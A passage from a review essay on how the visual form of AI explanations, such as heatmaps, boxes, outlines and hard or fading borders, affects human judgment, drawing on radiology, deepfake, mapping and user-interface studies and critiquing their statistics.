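That approach is right about 95% of the time. If the person instead tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid, the two together are right only 85% of the time, which is worse than copying the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with several models of how the two sources might combine, and it matched some of the least efficient ones.

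This is probably the best evidence for the sceptical view. If the main problem is that people combine their own judgment badly with the system's, presenting the same estimate more clearly won't help much. But the aid's estimate applied to the whole image, and there was no target to locate. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of a display that directs attention to one area or covers part of the picture. It also doesn't compare a bare answer with a graded one, since the aid always gave an estimate of strength.

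A later experiment, which used tables instead of images, found larger effects of format. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed predictions by 283 people who used grades, debts and other data to judge whether students would drop out of university. People made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some also saw how important each piece of data was to the suggestion, shown as red and green highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

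When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people changed their minds 43% of the time. The odds of changing were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. Highlights had no significant effect. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95% intervals are about 1.2 to 21 for the chart and 2 to 22 for text), but they suggest that format can make an explanation more persuasive.

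Persuading people to switch to the AI's answer helps only when that answer is right. Among people without experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. Treating the first number as a hit rate and the second as a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.11. For all participants and formats together, the rates were 48% and 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.36. The text seems to have made people without AI experience more willing to agree with the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

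However, some of the difference between formats could come from the AI. The groups with charts and text worked with a real model, but the groups with highlights and with no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and worked backwards from them to calculate the importance of each piece of data. The analysis was also exploratory, and the figures for people without AI experience are descriptive.

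Many participants barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. On that question the AI agreed with each participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. A red box on an X-ray is harder to overlook than a sentence below a table, which is another reason not to apply these results to detection tasks.

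### Adding a heatmap to the answer

Other experiments compare a heatmap with no heatmap. They test the sceptic's claim that a highlight is useless unless it gives people something they need, but they can't show whether boxes work better than heatmaps.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms in photographs. Given a photograph, it ranks similar ones from its database. The researchers gave some participants a button that overlaid a heatmap on a pair of images, showing which areas contributed most to their similarity.

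People submitted a ranked list of hotels and scored 1 if the correct hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second and 0 if it was missing. On the hard images, the average score was 0.69 with the heatmap and 0.63 without it. On the easy images, it was 1.00 with the heatmap and 0.98 without it, which left little room for improvement. The heatmap had no significant effect on accuracy, time or overall confidence.

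One of the researchers' examples suggests why. The system rated two rooms as similar because of the decorative scarves on the beds, and the heatmap correctly highlighted them. But the scarves had different stripes, and the lamps differed too. Knowing where the system had found a similarity wasn't enough to tell whether the rooms matched.

Still, this null result is weak. A rough 95% interval for the effect on the hard images, based on the standard error from the researchers' model, runs from −0.09 to 0.21, so the heatmap could have made people slightly worse or raised their scores by a third. The analysis also included only 45 of the 54 people who took part, 26 without the heatmap and 19 with it. Seven of the nine people left out had never opened the heatmap. Removing them weakens the random assignment, because people who choose to use such a feature may differ from people who ignore it.

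In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 68 participants to look at street scenes and predict which vehicles an object detector would find and where it would report a vehicle that wasn't there. The participants then studied 32 images with coloured boxes marking the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. One group could also switch to saliency maps for the same images. Finally, everyone made predictions about new images.

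After this training, both groups were better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output. Neither group improved at predicting which vehicles the detector would find. The saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these results.

The likely reason is that people already looked at the right features. To test this, Qi and colleagues mapped where participants had looked, removed the most-viewed areas of each image step by step and measured how the detector's confidence changed. The gaze maps identified the features the detector relied on about as well as the saliency maps did. A heatmap that highlights the wheels and windows of a car adds little if the viewer would have looked there anyway.

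Saliency methods also usually produce no map for an object the detector missed, so a heatmap can't show why the detector missed it. Changing the heatmap's colours or borders wouldn't fix this. This supports the sceptic's point about content, although the participants were learning to predict the detector, not using it to find vehicles.

### Target detection and the size of the studies

Müller's review leaves out the tasks in which location should help most. Müller reasonably removed several studies of target detection because they compared people who had both the AI's answer and a map with people who had neither, so any benefit could have come from the answer alone. Müller also excluded simulated explanations, which ruled out controlled experiments on highlights, such as the one with chocolate moulds.

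In older research on visual inspection, correct highlights consistently improved performance, and Müller thinks the task explains the difference. Someone searching a suitcase for a knife mainly needs to know where it is, while someone trying to tell two species of birds apart can already see the bird and needs to know how to interpret it.

If most of the null results in the review come from tasks where the highlight gave people nothing they needed, we can't use them to judge whether shape matters in detection. Every version of such a highlight will perform about equally, even if shape makes a large difference to someone looking for a tumour. In the 1993 circle experiments, where location did matter, the circle still helped more than the location did.

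Small studies are also bad at ruling out differences that would matter in practice. Suppose people find 80% of tumours with heatmaps and 85% with boxes, a difference that a hospital would care a great deal about. If different people use each format, an experiment needs about 900 independent answers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 20 people per format and 20 tumours each, there would be only 400 answers per format, and the experiment would miss the difference more often than not.

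## The view that drawing style changes what the explanation is taken to say

People also have to work out what a highlight means, a step left out of both arguments so far. If a red patch on a scan fades to yellow on one side, a radiologist could take the yellow to mean that the tumour extends that way, or that the AI is unsure where it ends. A box around the same area would suggest neither.

The third view is that people read this kind of meaning into drawing choices whether or not the designer intended it. An explanation's content then depends partly on its style, so nobody can judge the two separately.

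### One set of numbers, several pictures

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, show how much a picture can change while the scores it is drawn from stay the same. Their main example is a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. A network labelled it "fireboat", and an attribution method scored each pixel's contribution to that label. The obvious way to draw the result is to make each pixel's brightness proportional to its score. This lights up the water jets on the left and little else, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the network recognised the boat by those jets.

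That conclusion would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because the picture looks much like one that shows only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which hold 7.7% of the total score. The rest is spread thinly over a huge number of pixels. To see the pixels that make up 75% of the positive score, a viewer would need to make out some with only about 1/25 of the top pixel's score. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, such a pixel gets a level of about 10, which looks black.

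One remedy is to clip the scores by treating everything above the 99th percentile as equal. The same pixel's score is then a fifth of the maximum, which gives it a visible level of about 50. However, viewers can no longer tell the top 1% of pixels apart.

Sundararajan and colleagues propose four principles for such drawings:

- Graphical integrity: brightness should match the size of the score.
- Coverage: most of the important features should be visible.
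- Morphological clarity: the marks should form clear shapes instead of speckle.
- Layer separation: the viewer should be able to see both the image and the marks.

The four principles conflict, so no drawing satisfies all of them fully, and a designer has no neutral option. Clipping improves coverage but reduces integrity. Software can make shapes clearer by filling small holes and deleting stray dots, but if the network relies on a fine, noisy texture, this removes the evidence of it. An outline leaves the image visible but doesn't show the differences in score inside the line.

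Five ophthalmologists then graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. After grading each photograph, they compared two drawings of the same attribution map. They preferred both proportional drawings and outlines to clipped drawings, each by about two to one.

The doctors' reasons bear more directly on the third view than their preferences do. They complained more often of missed important features with the proportional version, and of highlighted irrelevant features with the clipped version. People make the same complaints about an inaccurate AI, but here both versions showed the same scores from the same network. A doctor who saw only one version could easily have blamed the network for an omission that came from the brightness scale.

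The experiment measured only which drawings the doctors preferred, so it doesn't show that any of them led to better diagnoses. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic accuracy would have been the better test. The clean-up step also probably deleted some small features before the software drew the outlines, so the outlines differed from the clipped version in more than style. Doctors mentioned missing features in 31 of the 36 cases where they did not prefer the outline.

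### Judging whether a map fits an object

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) tested whether the way a saliency map is displayed changes how well it seems to fit an object. The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for photographs of animals and other everyday objects. They chose maps with an imperfect fit because they expected the display to make no difference when the fit was very good or very bad. A third of the maps covered most of the object but also a lot of background, a third covered only a small part of the object, and the rest overlapped it partially.

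Ninety people took part, 49 recruited online and 41 students. Each judged 60 maps in one type of display. Thirty saw heatmaps, thirty saw contours with five lines, and thirty saw masks, which show only the areas above a threshold.

For each map, the screen showed nine versions with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and a photograph with a line marking the object. People selected every version that captured the object well, or none. The highlighted area was supposed to cover most of the object, including its most characteristic parts, and little else. The main measure was the number of versions a person selected, from zero to nine.

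The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how much the quality of the fit affected acceptance. For every rise of 0.1 in IoU, the overlap measure from the aquarium experiment, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly.

People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, accepting 3.6 versions of the former on average and 2.4 of the latter. This tolerance depended on the display:

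| Display | Versions accepted when the map covered too much (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Contours | 4.2 |
| Heatmap | 3.9 |
| Mask | 2.6 |

The researchers think people use the colour gradation in a heatmap to discount weakly highlighted areas. On one photograph of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, apparently ignoring the dim colour around the bear and the dark band across its waist. Another participant accepted only three of the nine masks made from the same map. In a mask, the dark band becomes a gap that splits the bear in two.

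A difference of 1.3 to 1.6 versions out of nine is substantial, and all three groups saw the same saliency maps. However, the number of settings people accept isn't quite the same as how well they think a particular picture fits. In the researchers' scheme, a mask is a heatmap whose minimum and maximum settings coincide, so every pixel is fully on or fully off, and a small change in the threshold can remove half of a bear. Contours and most heatmaps probably change more gradually, so someone who accepts one version will tend to accept similar ones. The difference may arise partly because masks are more sensitive to their settings.

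Designers have to choose a setting, so sensitivity to settings would still matter to them. A second analysis found that people preferred higher cut-offs, which shrink the highlighted area, for maps that covered too much, and lower cut-offs for maps that covered too little. They also accepted higher cut-offs with contours than with masks. The complexity of the object's shape did not change the effect of the display.

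### When colour stands for a diagnosis

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, measured whether doctors diagnosed correctly, which makes their experiment more relevant to detection. It is the bone-fracture study from Müller's review. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists decided whether each of 18 X-rays of vertebrae showed a fracture. They always had an AI's verdict and a Grad-CAM heatmap, which they could slide over the X-ray.

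The researchers varied the heatmap's level of detail and its colour scheme. Nine X-rays came with a fine map, computed from the second-to-last layer of the network, and the other nine with a coarse map from the last layer. One group of doctors saw the ordinary gradient between red and blue. The other group saw maps in which the hue showed the AI's diagnosis, red for a fracture and blue for none, and stronger colour meant greater importance.

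Doctors had suggested the second scheme in earlier work because an ordinary heatmap doesn't show at a glance which diagnosis it explains, but the scheme turned out to be worse. The table gives the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

| Doctors | Advantage of fine over coarse maps | Advantage of ordinary over diagnostic colours |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 1.3 | 9.7 |
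| Five years or more | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| All | 4.1 | 4.9 |

The map's level of detail made a significant difference only for experienced doctors, and its colour scheme only for less experienced ones. Famiglini and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors can relate a fine map to the anatomical details they already look for, while less experienced doctors cope less well with an unfamiliar colour scheme.

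If that is right, it supports the idea that a drawing's meaning depends on the viewer, but it also means that fine maps and ordinary colours are not better for everyone. A hospital could improve a display for its senior radiologists without helping the junior ones.

The evidence that the groups differ is weak, though. Each feature's effect was in the same direction in both groups, and the researchers report no test of whether the effects differed by experience. The results could equally mean that ordinary colours help everyone a little and the study was too small to show it among experienced doctors.

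The statistical significance of these results looks overstated, because the researchers resampled their data to a size of 100 before calculating it, which makes 16 doctors count as a much larger group. Their 95% interval for the overall advantage of fine maps is 4.5 to 5.9 points, which excludes the observed 4.1. The overall figure for colour is also hard to reconcile with the separate figures for fine maps (8.3 points) and coarse maps (5.6 points), which average about 7.

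Both comparisons also changed more than drawing style. Fine and coarse maps come from different layers and can highlight different places. For one rare fracture, the fine map highlighted a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the coarse map mainly highlighted a part of the bone that this type of fracture doesn't involve. Drawing the coarse map better would not have corrected its location. The fine and coarse maps also accompanied different X-rays, although doctors rated the two sets as similarly difficult.

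The comparison of colours has a different problem, which is that doctors with ordinary heatmaps received the AI's verdict as text, while the others had to infer it from the hue. The second group's lower accuracy could come from misreading either the verdict or the map. For someone used to ordinary heatmaps, a strong blue patch marks an unimportant area, but in the diagnostic scheme it marks the area that contributed most to the verdict of "no fracture". Misreading the patch in this way would be a clear case of style changing meaning, but the researchers didn't ask the doctors what they took the colours to mean.

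Doctors tended to be more confident with fine maps, and the difference was clearest in the group with diagnostic colours, which was the less accurate group overall. A drawing that makes doctors more confident in their reading therefore doesn't necessarily make the reading more accurate.

### Hard and fading borders

People can read meaning into a border, such as the edge of the pale blue circle that a phone's map app draws around the dot marking the user's estimated position. According to *Visualizing Location Uncertainty on Mobile Devices* (Ranasinghe, Krukar and Kray, 2018), the circle on Android phones has by default only a 68% chance of containing the user's true position. Yet if its edge ran along a riverbank, someone walking nearby would naturally conclude that they must be on the circle's side of the river. If the blue faded out across the water instead, the walker would be more likely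 to realise that they could be on the other bank.

Psychologists call the first kind of reasoning containment. People who reason this way treat places inside a border as alike and as different from those outside, even when the underlying values change gradually. *Decision making with visualizations*, a 2018 review, describes an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2016) that compared the two drawings of the blue circle. People were more likely to reason by containment when the circle had a hard edge than when it faded.

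The official US hurricane forecast map shows a cone that should contain the storm's path about two thirds of the time. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues (2020) asked 40 students to decide whether to evacuate towns at different positions. The students saw either a cone or 18 small squares that sped across the map along possible paths, 12 of them within the area the cone would have covered.

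Towns just outside the cone were only about a centimetre further out on the screen than towns just inside it. Yet in the researchers' statistical model, the evacuation rate fell by about 27 percentage points across the cone's edge, compared with about 9 points over the same distance with the moving squares. This happened even though the instructions had stated that the cone contained only 67% of the predicted paths. The cone also seemed to make its interior look uniformly dangerous. People evacuated 94% of towns near the centre when shown the cone and 72% when shown the squares, and widening the cone did little to lower the evacuation rate there.

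This fits "inside counts, outside does not" quite well, but the squares' lack of a border may not explain all of the difference. They also moved and vanished after about 150 milliseconds, while the cone stayed on the screen.

Experiments on tornado warnings suggest that people don't take a hard border entirely literally. McPherson, Thomas and Klockow (2015), in *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118*, analysed decisions by 5,564 people who had to protect an imaginary airport from a tornado or keep it open. Some saw a short warning area with a hard border and others saw a long one. People protected the airport less often the further it was from the storm, even inside the warning area, so they inferred a gradual decline in risk that the map didn't show.

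One location was just outside the short area but inside the long one, and people protected an airport there about equally often with either map. Protection fell most sharply between the second and third of the four locations, even on the map where the border enclosed both. People seem to have divided the map into "near the storm" and "far from it" on their own. The border did matter at the furthest location, where people were more likely to protect the airport if the long area included it.

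*Individuals' Responses to Tornado Warning Polygons* reports a similar result from 155 students. They judged the risk highest in the middle of a warning area, lower just inside its edge, and lower still, but not zero, just outside it.

Hard borders therefore influence people's judgments in some tasks, but people still use some of what they know about storms. The tornado experiments also suggest that colour can carry unintended meaning, since McPherson and colleagues concluded that cool colours may lead people to underestimate the threat.

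A fading edge does not always lead to better judgments. Barrett, Hegarty and colleagues (2015), in *Interpreting Visualizations of Uncertainty on Smartphone Displays*, gave people a known location and asked which of two phones had estimated it better. With faded circles, which show the probabilities more faithfully, people tended to choose the circle closer to the true location. With uniform circles, they tended to choose the smaller one, a strategy that took more account of uncertainty and produced more accurate answers.

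In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues found that drawing style had less effect. People assumed they were at the centre of the region whether it was drawn as a circle or a fading patch, and the style didn't change how they combined two uncertain estimates.

The position of the border can matter as much as its sharpness. In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions* (2024), people understood the likelihood of a tornado better when the map showed probabilities than when it showed only a plain area. But they made better decisions overall with the probability map only when the plain area's border marked a probability of around 30%. When it marked 10%, their decisions were about equally good with either map.

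These experiments used maps of storms and phone positions, so applying their findings to AI highlights is an inference. If people read the borders of AI highlights in the same way, an outline drawn at half the maximum score would make an area at 51% of the maximum look relevant and its neighbour at 49% look irrelevant. A radiologist might then underestimate how far a tumour extends.

A heatmap would avoid that sharp division, but readers could mistake its fading edge for uncertainty about the tumour's border, which Grad-CAM does not calculate. A fade on a hurricane map can represent a calculated probability, whereas on a Grad-CAM heatmap it represents a falling contribution to the classifier's score, and much of its smoothness comes from interpolation. Readers could also mistake blue areas for a sign that the tissue there is healthy.

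### Reading a map and finding a target

One objection to all this is that judging a map is a different task from finding a target. In *Graphical Perception*, the object was already outlined, and people only had to compare the map with it. The ophthalmologists had also graded each photograph before they saw the drawings. A radiologist who doesn't yet know whether there is a tumour can't check how well a heatmap fits it.

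*Graphical Perception* separates three steps. A person first takes in the image and the highlight, then judges how well they match, and finally makes a decision. The experiment measured only the second step, and a better apparent match doesn't guarantee a better decision. For example, a saliency map may fit a beagle closely while the model's answer is "grass". Someone who accepts the map would wrongly assume that the model had recognised the dog. People's greater tolerance for heatmaps and contours could therefore be a disadvantage if it makes them accept explanations they should question.

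Changes in the first step don't always affect the decision either. *Decision making with visualizations* describes a weather-map experiment in which making the relevant features more conspicuous drew people's eyes to them but didn't improve their answers until they had been taught how to interpret those features. This supports the reply, since the change of style affected where people looked without affecting how well they performed. But it also suggests that an untrained user may look straight at a highlight and still not know what to do with it.

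The fracture experiment comes closest to answering the objection, because doctors had to make a diagnosis. But the X-rays were cropped around the vertebrae and the AI had already given its result, so the doctors had little searching to do. For detection, the third view is most plausible after someone has looked at the highlight and has to decide whether to trust it and whether to check the tissue just beyond its edge. Testing this would require people to search for targets with different drawings of the same saliency map, then say what they thought the colours and borders meant.

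## Experiments that compare boxes or outlines with heatmaps

Five trainee radiologists in Seoul searched the same chest X-rays three times, with one AI system's findings shown once as outlines, once as heatmaps and once as both. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, report that the trainees found slightly more abnormalities with heatmaps than with outlines. But physicians surveyed by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, rated boxes well above heatmaps.

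Both results could be right, since a display can help people notice things without being pleasant to use. But the two studies used different kinds of heatmap, and only the Seoul study is known to have kept the AI's findings the same across formats.

### One set of findings, three displays

The X-rays came from 249 people who went to an emergency department with symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain. Each person also had a CT scan, which shows much more than an X-ray, so an experienced chest radiologist could use the scans to decide what the trainees should have found. There were 177 clinically significant abnormalities in 162 of the X-rays.

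A commercial AI system marked suspected abnormalities, gave each a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and displayed those that scored at least 15%. The outline version drew a plain line around each area and showed the score beside it as a number. The heatmap version covered each area with a patch whose colour showed the score, with red for high confidence and blue for low. The third version had the line, the number and the colour.

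The colour in these heatmaps showed how confident the system was in a finding, whereas Grad-CAM colours show how much each area contributed to a classification. The coloured patches also covered only the suspected abnormalities, so the rest of the lungs was not tinted blue.

Each trainee read every X-ray in all three formats, with at least a month between readings. The researchers randomised the order of the formats for each trainee and each X-ray, so practice shouldn't have favoured any format, whereas it could have in the eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues.

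| Measure | Outline | Heatmap | Both | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities detected | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Specificity | 89.4% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 70.1% |

Sensitivity is the hit rate per X-ray, where a hit means that the trainee correctly identified at least one of the key abnormalities. Specificity is the share of X-rays without a significant abnormality that the trainee correctly called normal, or one minus the false alarm rate. The trainees' percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from those calculated from the raw counts.

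In those counts, the five trainees together found 562 abnormalities with outlines and 587 with heatmaps, out of 885 opportunities, or one more for every 35 abnormalities. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.043), and the difference in sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.129). There was stronger evidence that the combined display was better than the outline (p = 0.004 for detection and 0.007 for sensitivity). A strict correction for comparing three formats would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The combined display's advantage over the outline would remain significant, but the heatmap's would not.

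The comparison between the outline and the combined display is also the cleaner one, because both had the line and the number and differed only in the added colour. Detection was 3.6 percentage points higher with the colour, with a rough 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, of 1.2 to 6.0 points. Adding the line and the number to the heatmap gained only 0.7 points, which was not significant. The colour seems to have helped, but this could be because of its visibility or the confidence it conveyed, and this design can't separate the two.

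The trainees might also have become readier to report something. With the combined display they scored 573 hits out of 810, compared with 547 with outlines, and made 52 false reports out of 435, compared with 50. If only their criterion for reporting had changed, the formula for d′ implies about 8 extra false reports alongside the 26 extra hits, but there were only 2. This hints at better discrimination, but a difference of six false reports is too small to distinguish that from a lower criterion.

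### What the trainees left out

The AI alone detected 144 of the 177 abnormalities, while the average trainee found 112 with outlines, 117 with heatmaps and 119 with both. Even with both, the average trainee did not report at least 25 abnormalities that the AI had marked. Adding heatmaps to outlines narrowed the gap between the trainees and the AI by about a fifth.

Hong and colleagues infer that the trainees rejected many correct detections, and suggest that making readers trust the system more could matter as much as improving it. That inference is sound, but the trainees had good reason to be wary. The AI raised a false alarm on 26 of the 87 X-rays without a significant abnormality, while the average trainee misreported only 10. Applying the formula to the raw counts gives a d′ of about 1.7 for the trainees in every format and about 1.5 for the AI alone, so the trainees were no worse than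 the AI at telling abnormal from normal, but were stricter about reporting an abnormality. A display that made them accept more of the AI's suggestions would probably have made them accept more of its false alarms.

The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether any of the three displays helped the trainees. It shows only that they did better with some displays than with others.

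### Small nodules and large hazy areas

If the circle experiments are a guide, an outline should help more with small nodules than with large hazy areas. The Seoul experiment's results by type of abnormality weakly support this.

| Abnormality | Outline | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | 61.8% | 57.5% | 61.8% |
| Air-space opacity (a hazy area, as in pneumonia) | 66.0% | 69.5% | 71.3% |
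| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 82.9% | 97.1% | 97.1% |

Nodules and masses were the only type that the trainees found more often with outlines than with heatmaps, but the difference was only 6 finds out of 145 and wasn't significant (p = 0.168). The pneumothorax result was significant, but there were only seven such cases and the difference was five finds. With this many types and formats to compare, a p-value below 0.05 will sometimes occur by chance.

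Another possible explanation for the nodule result is that the coloured patch hid faint nodules. If so, the combined display, which had the same colour, should also have done worse than the outline, but the trainees found 89 of 145 nodules with each. If the pattern is real, the line may have made up for any harm from the colour, or it may have helped by marking the border. The numbers are too small to test these explanations.

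### Five readers

Detection rates varied much more between trainees than between formats. The standard deviation between trainees was about 11 percentage points with outlines, while the outline and heatmap rates differed by about 3 points. The standard deviation was smallest with the combined display, at about 9 points, but this reduction was far from significant. With so few trainees, one who does poorly with outlines could noticeably lower the average.

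The five trainees were also co-authors of the paper. They couldn't have known in advance which display would perform best, but they knew the experiment was about displays, which might have made them pay more attention to the highlights than a busy doctor would. The system drew outlines, so the result may not apply to boxes.

In *Comparison of graphical user interfaces for computer-aided detection of Barrett's neoplasia*, Jong, Jukema and colleagues (2024) compared boxes with heatmaps for one endoscopy detection system. The readers were 37 endoscopists from six countries, more than seven times as many as in the Seoul study, and they assessed 70 videos of the oesophagus.

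### Physicians who preferred boxes

Wagner and Schlippe's survey had 33 participants, of whom 15% were medical students and only 12% worked in radiology. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, including boxes, heatmaps, written reports and chatbots, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation.

| Rating | Box | Heatmap | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
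| Understandability | 3.67 | 2.73 | 3.24 |
| Completeness | 2.91 | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| Speed | 3.36 | 2.06 | 2.64 |
| Applicability in practice | 3.55 | 2.42 | 2.64 |

The heatmap scored worse than no explanation on every measure except completeness. Participants apparently found a diagnosis easier to understand on its own than with a heatmap. A heatmap gives a doctor more to work out because its colours don't correspond to anything doctors normally see on an X-ray, whereas a box looks like a mark a colleague might have drawn.

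Boxes did even better with a written report, scoring 4.18 for understandability and 3.88 for applicability. A heatmap with a report scored 2.88 for applicability. The low scores for completeness suggest that doctors welcomed the report because neither a box nor a heatmap shows what abnormality the AI detected in the marked area.

Participants rated how fast each explanation seemed, and Wagner and Schlippe conclude from these ratings that heatmaps slow diagnosis down. They did not time the diagnoses, so it is unclear whether heatmaps actually slowed them.

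The participants also made diagnoses themselves, with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation. They made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps, which agrees with the ratings, but two cases per format are too few to show that the format caused the errors. If the incorrect case with the heatmap was harder than the one with the box, people would make more mistakes with the heatmap even if format had no effect. More participants wouldn't help, because they would all see the same two images for each format.

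Nothing in the paper indicates that the researchers matched the cases. In their examples, the heatmap accompanies a diagnosis of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), while the box accompanies one of pneumothorax. A classifier also produced the heatmap, whereas the box came from a technique designed to locate abnormalities. Besides looking clearer, the box may therefore have marked a more accurate location or a disease that was easier to spot.

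About half of the participants trusted the AI's false diagnoses, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Even with the top-rated combination of box and report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

### Why tidy drawings win votes

When people choose between several drawings of the same explanation, they tend to pick the one with the clearest shapes. Padmanabhan and colleagues, whose toolkit explains object detectors' outputs, tested this by showing 52 people photographs in which every detected object had a coloured box. The pixels that had mattered for each detection were marked in the same colour as its box. Each photograph came in four versions, which summarised these pixels with ellipses, drew contour lines at two levels, showed clusters of dots, or drew a polygon around each cluster.

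Each person voted three times for the version that best summarised the detections and their explanations, or for none of them. The polygons got 89 of the 156 votes, or 57%. The other three versions got 49 votes in total, and 18 votes went to "none", mostly for photographs with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones. People chose ellipses only when there were one or two objects.

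The dot and polygon versions differed almost entirely in form, since the polygons enclosed the same clusters of pixels that the dots displayed. Dots show exactly which pixels mattered, while a polygon also includes pixels that didn't. People seem to have accepted this loss of detail in exchange for a shape, much like an irregular bounding box, that they could take in at a glance.

This preference is weak evidence about detection, because the objects already had boxes and labels, participants didn't have to find anything, and an ordinary heatmap wasn't among the options.

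*Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of drawing the same saliency maps. The maps were for ten deepfakes, videos in which software had altered a person's face. Each map was drawn as a smoothed heatmap, as an ellipse, as a set of highlighted spots and as whole facial features such as the eyes or mouth. The 34 participants scored each drawing from 0 to 5 for how much it helped them detect the deepfake. More structured drawings tended to score higher, and whole facial features scored highest.

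The top-rated drawing used additional information, though. To highlight an entire mouth, the software relied on a separate model that divides faces into parts to locate it. Viewers could then see that the system had flagged the mouth, which a blurred patch on the lower face leaves unclear.

This score also recorded participants' opinions. They saw the real video next to the fake one, so they already knew the answer when they judged how helpful the drawing was. Baldassarre and colleagues also noticed that when the detector performed poorly and its maps were uninformative, people were dissatisfied with every drawing. Someone who doubts that visual form matters would expect this, since a better drawing can't correct a map that highlights the wrong thing.

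Preference tests remain common. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, 43 people looked at four heatmaps of each photograph and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. The instructions told them to favour heatmaps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad. This kind of vote can measure whether a heatmap looks like the researchers' idea of a good explanation, but people could vote for a neat heatmap that doesn't help them do anything better.

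### When the favourite display doesn't help

To compare preference with performance directly, the same people must both use a display and rate it. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* with ten radiologists, who looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, with 25 seconds for each. The AI's output appeared as text only, as text with a confidence score, or as text with a score and an overlay showing the location. As in the circle experiments, the researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve.

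| Display | Area under the curve | p-value against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with the overlay, but only the text version significantly improved performance. Tang and colleagues conclude that preference did not correspond to performance and recommend choosing an interface by testing how well people perform with it.

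That is good advice, although the experiment is weaker evidence against overlays than it seems. The text version was 0.05 better than no AI, with a p-value below 0.001. The version with the score was 0.05 worse, with a p-value of 0.46. Since the two differences are the same size, the second estimate must be much less certain. For the overlay, a rough 95% interval based on the p-value runs from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.07, so the overlay could have helped about as much as the text did.

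The time limit may also have mattered. Radiologists had 25 seconds to look at the X-ray, read the text, interpret a score and check an overlay, which may have left too little time for the X-ray itself. The same overlay might be useful with more time. Because the overlay always appeared with the score, we can't tell what effect it would have had alone.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) has a similar problem because of the order in which people saw text and pictures. Participants first diagnosed a plain X-ray, then saw a heatmap, and finally read the AI's verdict and its confidence. When the AI was right, they were significantly more accurate after reading the verdict than with the plain X-ray. But by then they had also seen the heatmap, so the gain can't be credited to the text alone.

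A visual explanation can work better than text if it makes the evidence easier to see. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design*, asked 298 people how certain they were that a video was fake, then gave them an AI's verdict and let them answer again. One group got the verdict as a sentence, while the other saw a replay of the video that exaggerated the movement of suspicious areas, so that a fake face rippled and warped but a real one looked the same as before.

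People followed the AI more often with the distorted videos than with the text. They were also more accurate and more confident, particularly with fakes that were moderately or very hard to spot. By contrast, Josephs and colleagues cite two earlier attempts in which saliency maps of the suspicious areas did not make people engage with the AI any more than text did. The distortion enlarges the flaw, whereas a heatmap only shows viewers where to look, and they may still not be able to see it.

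However, the AI's verdict in this experiment was always correct, so people were more accurate the more often they agreed with it. A display that was merely more persuasive would have produced the same result.

### Why ratings and detection scores disagree

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | People | Task | Formats | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
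| Hong and colleagues | 5 trainee radiologists | Find abnormalities on chest X-rays | Outline, heatmap, both | Confidence shown as a number, a colour or both | Most found with both, fewest with outlines |
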